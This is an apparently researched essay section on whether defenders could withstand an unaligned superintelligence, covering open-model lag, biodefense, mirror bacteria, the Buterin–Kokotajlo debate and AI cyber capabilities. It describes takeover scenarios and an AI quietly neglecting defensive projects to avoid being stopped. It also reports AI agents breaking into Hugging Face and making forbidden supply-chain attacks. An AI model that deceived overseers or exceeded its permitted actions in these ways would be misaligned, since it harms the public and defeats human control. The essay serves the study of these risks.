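Unless somebody shuts out all rivals in this way, others will eventually be able to do what the leader can do today. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leader may still keep its lead. As chips and training methods improve, the same performance gets cheaper, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also let everyone get more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spender can therefore stay ahead while its old capabilities spread to everybody else.

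The biggest spenders will then usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and they will have some time before others can reproduce them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this time to build defenses, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that even a much better model might fail to find a cure for a biological threat that a weaker one had designed. The biggest spenders may also miss dangers that first appear in small specialised models, which many people can afford to train.

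A lead in capability shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Computer programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest company can hardly do better than a student. If some military or scientific skill had a similar ceiling, the leader's only remaining advantage would be its ability to run more copies, and the result would depend much more on whether that skill favoured attack or defense. A developer can also lose its lead at once by publishing its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, or letting somebody steal them.

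The delay before anyone can download a model about as capable as the leader's is easier to measure than most things in this debate. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. Both estimates use an index that combines many capability tests.

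The result depends heavily on which tests one uses. *How far behind are open models* measures, on 17 sets of tests, how long after a closed model first reached a score an open model matched it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open model R1 matched several of its scores 4.3 months later. The lag was about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers had trained their open models on the public test questions or very similar ones. It was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown. The gap on real work may be larger still, though faults in the services that ran the open models could have lowered their scores on the private tests.

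For defense, skill at hacking matters more than general ability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. As The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes, people can easily bypass the safeguards on open models, and AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

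Other results suggest that the gap in hacking hasn't closed much further. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open release. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse than the most recent frontier models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry puts the lag at 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, a successor to one of the models in AISI's study.

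The newest estimates differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter controls on renting advanced chips and new obstacles to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one.

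A lead of a few months falls far short of the domination Barak has in mind. If AI capability doubled every four months, a four-month lead would make the aligned side twice as capable as its rival, and a 99-fold advantage would require a lead of more than two years. With a shorter lead, the aligned side could still dominate if it also had vastly more computers, so controlling computing power may matter more than having a slightly better model.

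These lags are between closed and open models, not between aligned and unaligned ones. Most people who download an open model don't want to attack anyone, and the first unaligned superintelligence could well be a closed model at the frontier. In that case, the aligned side would be several months behind and would have to survive long enough to catch up.

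## Could human bodies and habitats be defended?

If the aligned side has to catch up with an unaligned rival, people have to stay alive in the meantime. Writers who think attackers have the advantage usually cite disease, because germs copy themselves. An attacker only has to make a little of a contagious virus, and the people who catch it will spread it, but defenders have to manufacture every mask and every dose of vaccine and then get them to billions of people.

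Germs also have weaknesses. They can't plan, and a good air filter catches a virus regardless of its genes. An attacker has to make the first batch in a laboratory, where the work is slow and often fails. Defenders therefore have several chances to stop an attack, some before it begins.

### Layers of defense

Screening DNA orders can stop an attack before it starts. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the buyer is. They only have to finish before they ship the order, so speed isn't the main difficulty. But a buyer may find a company that doesn't check, and a list of known dangerous sequences may not include a newly designed one. A survey of 375 AI tools for biology found that developers had added safeguards to only 3% of them.

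Laboratories can detect a spreading disease by testing sewage, air or samples from patients, but the most common tests look for genetic sequences that scientists already know. To catch a new disease, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything that shouldn't be there. They have to do this while few people are infected, so that there is still time to act.

Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light slow diseases that spread through the air. People have to install them beforehand, but they then work all the time and need no warning. Most people will wear masks and protective suits only after a warning. This equipment has to be stocked locally by then, because factories can't make billions of masks and suits in a week. None of these defenses helps much against diseases spread by food, water or insects.

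Vaccines and drugs can end an epidemic, but developers usually have to know which pathogen they are targeting before they can start. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and most people waited longer for a dose.

Suppose 1,000 people catch an engineered disease on the first day, and the number who have caught it doubles every three days. Half the world will have caught it after 66 days. The time left for a vaccine depends on how early somebody notices the disease and on whether clean air has slowed it down:

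| Share of people infected when somebody notices | Days until half the world is infected, doubling every 3 days | The same, doubling every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 57 | 227 |
| One in 10,000 | 37 | 147 |
| One in 100 | 17 | 68 |

Eleven months would be too slow in every case. A vaccine that reached everyone within 100 days would beat this deadline in two of the six cases. In both, clean air has slowed the disease and somebody has noticed it fairly early, but in one about 260 million people would already have caught it. Real epidemics slow down as people stay at home and fewer remain to infect, so the true times would be somewhat longer.

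The last layer is a sealed habitat, such as a bunker with its own filtered air, water and food. It can protect the people inside from almost any germ if they close the doors before someone brings the germ in and stay there until it is gone. But these habitats would hold only a few people unless the world prepared for years, and a germ might persist in the soil permanently.

### How much AI has helped novices so far

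Prevention is easier when few people can make a dangerous germ, and AI could increase their number. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial testing this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human help. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

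Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. In an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

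The AI models often gave people wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial recorded only nine successes on its main measure, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. It also tested models from mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since. Results from written tests were already more worrying, with OpenAI's o3 outperforming 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. But Hong and colleagues conclude that such tests don't show how useful a model will be in a real laboratory. Direct evidence about weapons is scarce because collecting it is usually illegal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange describes researchers who used AI to design variants of a known toxin but didn't make any of them, because that would have broken international law.

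The trial is therefore most relevant to misused AI and to an unaligned AI that still needs people to do its laboratory work. Such an AI would have to recruit them, and in 2025 inexperienced people usually failed even with good advice. A superintelligence would give better advice than the models in the trial, and one with its own robotic laboratory wouldn't need people.

### Buterin and Kokotajlo

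The best-known argument about whether these layers could stop a superintelligence is about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an unaligned AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the countryside with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. The weapons spread quietly until the AI triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

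Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that only one side in the scenario gets much better at fighting. The scenario also has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029, so medicine should have improved enormously too. He argued that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

Buterin gave a rough estimate for airborne diseases. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people an infected person infects on average when nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out if defenders can push that number below 1. He guessed that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast tests that tell people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system of the airways by a factor of 1.5:

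4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimated that together the measures would cut transmission by a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, and said this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. Measles has an R0 of roughly 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would just about stop it, but a 10-fold cut would not. The estimate assumes that the measures reach nearly everyone. If each measure worked as well as Buterin hopes but covered only half of the occasions when people infect each other, the combined factor would be less than 3, and measles would still spread quickly. An attacker might also design something more contagious than measles.

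But Buterin based these figures on technologies already under development, and he expects a world with superintelligence to do much better. He imagines tiny filters in people's noses and lungs, and a wearable device that makes and injects a remedy for any new infection. He grants that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but he argues that the AI couldn't count on a clean victory, and that a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

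He says such a defense is possible only if Consensus-1 does not control all the authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not influence people so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that people would probably have such wearables if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the unaligned ones, but his scenario has no aligned competitor. The first superintelligences in it are unaligned, and they use their lead to merge with rival companies or drive them out of business. Almost all new technology then comes from them, and they would sabotage any defense that might get in their way. The alignment researcher Abram Demski made a similar point in the discussion and added that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any specific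 plan humans can think of.

Kokotajlo accepted that an aligned rival could foil any particular attack by preparing carefully, but he doubted it would be close enough behind the unaligned AI. He thought a six-month lead would probably be too much, because the stronger AI could invent an attack the weaker one hadn't considered or find a way to undermine its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months.

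Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, replied that a six-month delay seemed fine, because an AI takeover and the spread of physical infrastructure would both take years. His argument is more convincing if the AI needs factories and robots before it can do without people, as Consensus-1 did. An AI willing to attack earlier might need only a laboratory, while its opponents would still have to fit filters in hundreds of millions of buildings.

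Davidson also thought people might catch an AI that was holding back on defense. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to do this again. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could run plenty of impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He thought some employees would suspect the truth but couldn't convince enough of the others. Lukas Finnveden argued that pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different from the situation he had been imagining, in which the company's leaders trusted the AI.

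Kokotajlo also thought survival would not be enough. He wrote that France might make its power grid impossible to hack, but it would then have to beat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. Viliam, another commenter, similarly argued that people in bunkers might survive for decades but couldn't build a rival economy underground without the AI noticing and bombing them.

Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. He concedes to Buterin that defenders could do more if superintelligence took longer to arrive, and that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned isn't the only option. They disagree about how far people can rely on protecting potential victims instead of pursuing attackers, which Buterin calls armoring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo would also prefer to protect victims, but points out that societies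 deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everybody body armor.

People may also fail to build defenses that they could build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Buterin admits that some of his countermeasures may seem unrealistic on a short timeline, although he thinks much faster automation would change that.

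Buterin mostly describes what defenders could build, while Kokotajlo mostly questions whether any defenders would be able to build it. Assuming that most superintelligences are aligned means assuming that such defenders exist. Under that assumption, Buterin has the stronger argument about ordinary airborne diseases, provided that the aligned side starts installing its defenses well before an attack.

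### Mirror bacteria

Buterin says that his argument doesn't cover mirror life, the most disputed biological danger. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not react to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it.

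*The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises a 300-page technical report on mirror life. According to the report, mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. This concern is fairly new. The geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror germs couldn't infect us, but he later signed a warning about them. Ornes writes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT began reading about mirror life to see whether it was worth worrying about, after the foundation Open Philanthropy started funding his biosecurity research in 2019.

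Specialists remain unsure. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a poll of 125 people, including biosafety officers, life scientists and policy analysts. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% answered "don't know", 34% said very or extremely risky, 27% moderately risky and 3% slightly risky. In *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, a non-biologist calls the technical report very helpful in explaining how a global catastrophe could happen, but remains doubtful.

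In his Windows on Theory essay, Barak claims that wiping out humanity would be extremely hard. In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that about fifty biologists who wanted to do as much damage as possible could in principle build mirror bacteria if nobody stopped them. He thought this would most likely kill the majority of people, with a substantial chance of killing more than 95%. He later said he meant a well-funded team with perhaps ten years to work, and that a superhuman AI could be faster. He also thought American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop such a project if they tried.

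Another commenter disagreed with Greenblatt, saying that mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people would eventually find ways to counter them. Greenblatt asked how people would cope if most large plants died. They might have to engineer new plants with new immune systems and spread them worldwide before agriculture collapsed. He thought antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, so he considered food the bigger problem. The commenter still found the scenario implausible but agreed there were probably easier ways to cause a similar disaster.

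Barak said he wasn't an expert in biology, but that governments could shut people in their homes for weeks or months and hand out gas masks while scientists looked for a solution. A commenter in the thread replied that these measures wouldn't help much against mirror bacteria and might make things worse. The commenter added that factories could mass-produce antibiotics against the bacteria, but that these wouldn't save most large plants.

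COVID-19 is also weaker evidence for Barak's side than he suggests. One commenter argued that the restrictions worked only because the virus wasn't deadlier, that countering the pandemic cost far more than creating such a virus would, and that governments used up political support they may need next time.

Nobody in this thread had measurements, but the usual layers of defense don't easily answer Greenblatt's question about plants. Clean air and quarantine slow germs that pass from person to person, but a mirror bacterium that could live in soil and water wouldn't need human contact to spread. Some people could conceivably survive by living and growing food in sealed buildings, but nobody has shown how to protect everyone. Prevention is much more promising. Mirror bacteria would be difficult to make, and a ban would sacrifice little because they would have few practical uses.

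### Nuclear weapons, replicating machines and physics

Nuclear weapons are easier to prevent than germs in one respect, because they don't multiply. An attacker who wants more bombs needs more uranium or plutonium, and producing it currently takes large industrial plants that are hard to hide. Better technology could change this. Barak gives the example of using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply.

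Humanity could also conceivably withstand a nuclear attack. Defenders can't count on intercepting every missile, so they probably couldn't save every city. But people could survive in shelters and unbombed areas if they had enough food to last through the darkness and cold that might follow a large war. Recovery would be far harder than after a war between states if an AI had robots ready to take over the ruins.

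One commenter on Barak's essay imagines a superintelligence building tiny factories that copy themselves as fast as bacteria. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it is, the defenders' machines could multiply equally fast, so resistance wouldn't be hopeless, but starting late would leave the defenders far behind. A side that starts ten doublings after its rival has about a thousandth as many machines. That is a delay of ten days if the machines double every day, or ten hours if they double every hour. A defense like Drexler's active shield would therefore have to be in place before the attack.

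Defenders couldn't resist at least one speculative danger, vacuum decay. According to some theories, empty space may not be in its most stable state. If something tipped a small region into a more stable one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Any warning would arrive at almost the same time as the destruction, so only prevention could work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Barak's essay suggests that preventing such dangers might take mass surveillance.

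There is good reason to worry less about vacuum decay than about disease. Nobody knows whether anything can trigger it, and high-energy particles from space have been colliding for billions of years without doing so. It would also destroy whatever the attacker wanted to keep, so an AI that wanted resources would have no reason to use it, although one that wanted to end all life might.

### Defense at the limit of technology

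Despite his claims about mirror bacteria, Greenblatt thinks people might be able to win a war against an unaligned AI, even one much more capable than humans, depending on which AI systems they could use and trust. He also guesses that defense isn't at a substantial disadvantage when both sides have technology about as good as it can get.

Defending people could require extreme changes to how they live. Greenblatt says everyone might have to live in a BSL-4 laboratory, the kind with the strictest protection against germs, or become an emulated mind, a working copy of a person's mind on a computer. If weapons could destroy any fixed target, even staying on Earth might be too dangerous. People might have to keep moving quickly and unpredictably, with accelerations that no human body could survive. He points out that people could avoid all this by never allowing an unaligned superintelligence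 to exist for long or do very much.

Even if he is right about the limit, people would first have to reach it. One of Barak's critics thought attackers might have an advantage of more than a hundred to one during some intermediate period of technological development. Sealed homes for eight billion people would take a long time to build, and nobody knows how to emulate a human mind.

People might also refuse, because moving into sealed buildings would be a greater sacrifice than any government asked for during COVID-19, and many people don't believe that a copy of their mind would be them. An aligned AI that follows instructions couldn't move them against their will, so it might have to defend them where they are. Emulated minds would be safe from germs, but someone who broke into the computers running them could delete them or change what they want.

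## Could computer systems be defended?

Defense would depend on secure computers even without emulated minds. Aligned superintelligences would run on computers from the start, and so would the power grids, laboratories and factories they protected. An attacker who took over the right machines could switch off the defenders, or steal copies of them and retrain the copies to fight for the other side.

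Scholars have argued for decades about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in hacking. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine common arguments for each side. He expects better AI to strengthen some and weaken others, so he doesn't think there is a single answer. The most promising arguments for defense start from the fact that people build computer systems and could build them differently.

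### Fighting on home ground

Network owners decide which machines to connect, which programs to run and who may open which files, whereas an army has to work with the terrain it has. Owners can also leave out any connection that would be too dangerous. Lohn gives the example of nuclear weapons, which governments can refuse to connect to the open internet even though doing so would be convenient. Backups, paper ballots and manual controls limit the damage if an attack succeeds.

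Developers also have their code before anyone else. They can have AI search it for flaws before release, and search again whenever better AI arrives. Once a program is running, its owner can inspect it with the most powerful AI she can afford. An intruder in her network has to use her computers or send data elsewhere, and she may notice either. But as Lohn points out, this doesn't help with software that anyone can download, because attackers can study it on their own machines.

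When one defender finds a flaw, she can warn all the others. Attackers who share their discoveries risk informing the defenders too.

Many owners don't know their networks well. Rob Joyce, who once ran the hacking team of the US National Security Agency, said that his staff put in the time to know a network better than the people who had designed it. AI could remove much of this advantage for attackers, because it can keep track of every machine and every alert, which few human teams manage.

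According to Lohn, the common wisdom is that the best attackers will get into any target if they have enough time. If so, expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. But, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, attackers would have this advantage only while there are flaws left to discover.

### Proving that a program is safe

Defenders can't establish that no flaws are left just by searching, because no number of examples can prove that a system is secure against everything. In *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, van Merwijk contrasts the defender's task with the attacker's, which is to show that a flaw exists and so takes only one example.

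Programmers already rule out some common classes of flaw by choosing a language that makes them impossible. Formal verification, van Merwijk's example of a general defense, rules out many more.

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its program never lets a customer overdraw her account. Its engineers start with a specification, which is an exact statement of what they want to be true. If b is the balance, the specification is

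b ≥ 0 at all times

Next they describe mathematically what the program does. When a customer asks to withdraw an amount w, the program follows this rule:

if w ≤ b, replace b with b − w; otherwise, do nothing

Then they prove that the rule can never break the specification. Suppose b is zero or more before a withdrawal. If w is at most b, the new balance, b − w, is also zero or more. If w is greater than b, the balance doesn't change. Since every account starts with a balance of at least zero and no withdrawal can push it below zero, the specification holds after any number of withdrawals. Engineers couldn't learn this by testing, because if the program stores b and w as 64-bit numbers, there are about 340 trillion trillion trillion combinations.

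Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the ones before. This is especially useful if an AI wrote the proof, because people don't have to trust the AI or even understand its reasoning. They only have to trust the checker and make sure that the statement the AI proved is the one they wanted proved.

Proofs about real programs can be far longer than the programs themselves. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Proofs that long took so much work that engineers could justify them only for small, important programs, but an AI that wrote proofs at low cost could extend them to much more of the world's software.

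Lohn writes that even a superintelligent AI could not directly break software that had been formally proven secure. This may be the best reason to think that a defender could hold out against a much more intelligent attacker. However, the proof depends on assumptions, and defenders would still have to make sure they hold.

### What the proof leaves out

The specification may be wrong. In the bank's program, nothing stops a customer from asking to withdraw −£100. That is less than her balance, so the program subtracts it, and her balance rises by £100. The proof is still correct, because the balance never fell below zero, but the bank has lost money. The engineers can fix this by requiring withdrawals to be positive. Listing everything that should never happen is much harder for a hospital or a power grid.

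The hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. In 2018, researchers announced that most modern processors could leak secrets from one program to another even if neither program contained a mistake. Hardware flaws can be hard to repair, and sometimes the only complete fix is a new chip.

People can also get around a proof's protection without breaking the software. An employee authorized to approve payments may approve the wrong one because someone has bribed, threatened or deceived her.

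Most encryption in use today has not been proven secure, though experts believe it would be very hard to break. Lohn warns that a sufficiently intelligent AI might break it unless people switch to methods that have been proven secure. The best-known of these, the one-time pad, needs a secret key as long as all the messages it protects combined, and someone has to deliver the key safely beforehand.

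Lohn thinks a superintelligence would be more likely to find an unexpected way around a proof's assumptions than to do something mathematically impossible. Defenders would therefore still have work to do, but much less than if they had to defend every line of code.

### Old systems and slow repairs

Very little of the world's software has such a proof, and much of it still has flaws for which its developers released fixes long ago. Owners often take weeks or months to install these fixes, called patches, and some never do. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this delay gives attackers a strong advantage against critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Operators may be unable to stop a machine to update it. The company that wrote its software may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version.

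They contrast this with Google's Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and can be more resilient. They are therefore more pessimistic about old and neglected systems than about software in general.

A published fix can help attackers by revealing a flaw in machines that haven't installed it. In November 2026, Google reported finding an AI system that used published fixes to attack websites that hadn't installed them. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes this as the first time Google's researchers had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved. According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks had shrunk to days and could shrink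 to hours.

Suppose a million machines share a flaw, and each day owners fix a tenth of the machines that are still vulnerable. Attackers who need a month to prepare will find about 42,000 machines still vulnerable, compared with 478,000 if they need a week and 900,000 if they need a day. AI can therefore help attackers a great deal by speeding up their preparation, even if it discovers no new flaws.

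Installing every fix at once is risky for owners because a fix can break something else. According to International Business Times Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws, grew by a record 17,500 entries or nearly so in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier. The head of the security company Palo Alto Networks partly blamed fixes and changed settings for recent outages at large companies. If a company installed 175 fixes a month and one in a thousand caused an outage, it would have an 88% chance of at least one outage within a year.

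Most companies also depend on code they didn't write. A single program may contain hundreds of components from other companies and from volunteers, and its owner may not know what they are. The NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to search for flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. It advises organisations to keep a list of the components they use, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. Shared components help defenders too, since one repair can protect thousands of products once their makers and owners have installed it.

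### How well AI can attack

AISI, the British institute that compared open and closed models, has also measured how quickly the best models are getting better at hacking. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimated how long a human expert would take to do each of a set of short, separate tasks. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculated the length of task at which an AI would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, this was 16 minutes.

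In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year instead of a threefold one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Only six tasks in the test would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how good such models were. The test also limited how much text a model could read and write, which lowered the scores.

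Separate tasks don't show whether an AI can carry out a whole attack, so AISI has the AI try to take over simulated company networks, called "ranges".

| Range | What the AI faced | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, undefended network; 32 steps | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security; no planted route; no security team | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

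AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, with help from a security company, and the NCSC helped to review the design. AISI had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. In the earlier ranges, the builders had deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that both models had found routes nobody had planted. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took less than about 15 hours, and a typical run cost $168. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 43 hours and $429. (An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, so the table leaves it out.)

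Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to the result. The researchers had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the network's protections for technical reasons. No real people used the network, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords.

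Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his remark that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks.

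OpenAI had reached a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra before AISI ran this test. *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies it as the first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own safety rules. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also found a large improvement over the older GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any of the hardest, "Elite" challenges.

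These tests show that AI attackers can succeed against some decent fixed defenses. They are much weaker evidence about a contest between an aligned superintelligence and an unaligned one, because nobody was using equally good AI to defend the systems.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders have been using the same abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected businesses and security researchers access to a specialised model. According to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, they found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. If the count of 100,000 for 2026 is a guide, that is more than the National Vulnerability Database gained in 2024 and 2025 together. The editorial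 considers such discoveries grounds for guarded optimism.

The work has also become cheap. An AI tool that Microsoft tried on the core of the Linux operating system took an average of 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw. At that price, defenders can search old code that no company would have paid a person to read.

OpenAI gives defenders access to its strongest cyber tools in stages. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* describes a plan to start with a small group of testers and then admit more users through a defensive program called Daybreak Blue. In November 2026, the security start-up Calif used another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, to find a serious flaw in Java, a programming language used by about 90% of the largest American companies. Calif worked with government agencies in five countries and with companies including Google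 and Microsoft to warn defenders, according to Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java*. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released a fix on the day Calif announced its discovery.

Calif used its early access much as Pilz and colleagues suggested leaders should use the time before others catch up. But the defenders' head start is short. Haigh cited an AISI estimate that open models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expected open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

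A four-month head start would be enough for a company that installs fixes within one or two months. Times Leader says many organisations normally take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws, but it also cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Four months would make almost no difference to a water plant that can't update its controls for ten years. And once developers publish a fix, attackers can use weaker AI to study it, so owners who haven't installed it may have only days to do so.

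Restricting the best tools also hinders defenders outside the program. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as an attack and interrupt it. Small organisations probably suffer most, since they have fewer experts of their own and are less likely to get special access.

But even ordinary models can help a novice. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models, despite having no coding experience. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites used. Otto reported it, but someone with worse intentions could have kept it secret.

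There is little evidence so far that criminals have had widespread success with AI. Google's researchers found that attackers had used only about 0.2% of the flaws discovered in the first half of 2026. This is encouraging, but at the same rate, attackers would still use 200 out of 100,000 flaws. The researchers could also count only the attacks that somebody had noticed.

For now, defenders are finding flaws much faster than they can repair them. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take internet-exposed systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them. Better AI could write and test the fixes, but people would still have to let it install them, and some old machines would need new hardware.

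### After the old flaws are gone

The discoveries of 2026 come from AI's first searches through decades of human-written code. One would expect these searches to find many old flaws at first, whether or not defenders will eventually run out of flaws to repair. The discoveries are therefore much better evidence about the dangers of this transition than about the long-run balance between superintelligences.

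Having AI search the same program repeatedly would be more informative. If each new flaw took much more work to find than the one before, even for better models, the optimists' theory would have stronger support. The record number of entries in October doesn't settle this, because people were searching more software with more AI. Programmers also keep adding code, and AI lets them add it faster.

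An aligned superintelligence might rewrite most of the world's important software and prove that the new version meets its specification. It would need permission from millions of owners, and someone would have to replace the chips and controllers that couldn't run the new code. An unaligned system already hiding in the old machines could interfere with the tools the defenders used to write and check their proofs. Defenders who finished before any such system existed would be in a far better position than those who started afterwards.

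The defending AI may also be the hardest part to secure. Engineers can specify mathematically that an account balance must never fall below zero, but nobody knows how to do the same for the requirement that an AI act in people's interests. According to Lohn, attackers have historically had more ways to deceive more capable AI models. If an AI can shut down machines to stop an intruder, an attacker who fools it can make it shut down the wrong ones.

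It might also cause harm without any attacker, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its assigned task in later tests. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models when the filters meant to block such behaviour were turned off.

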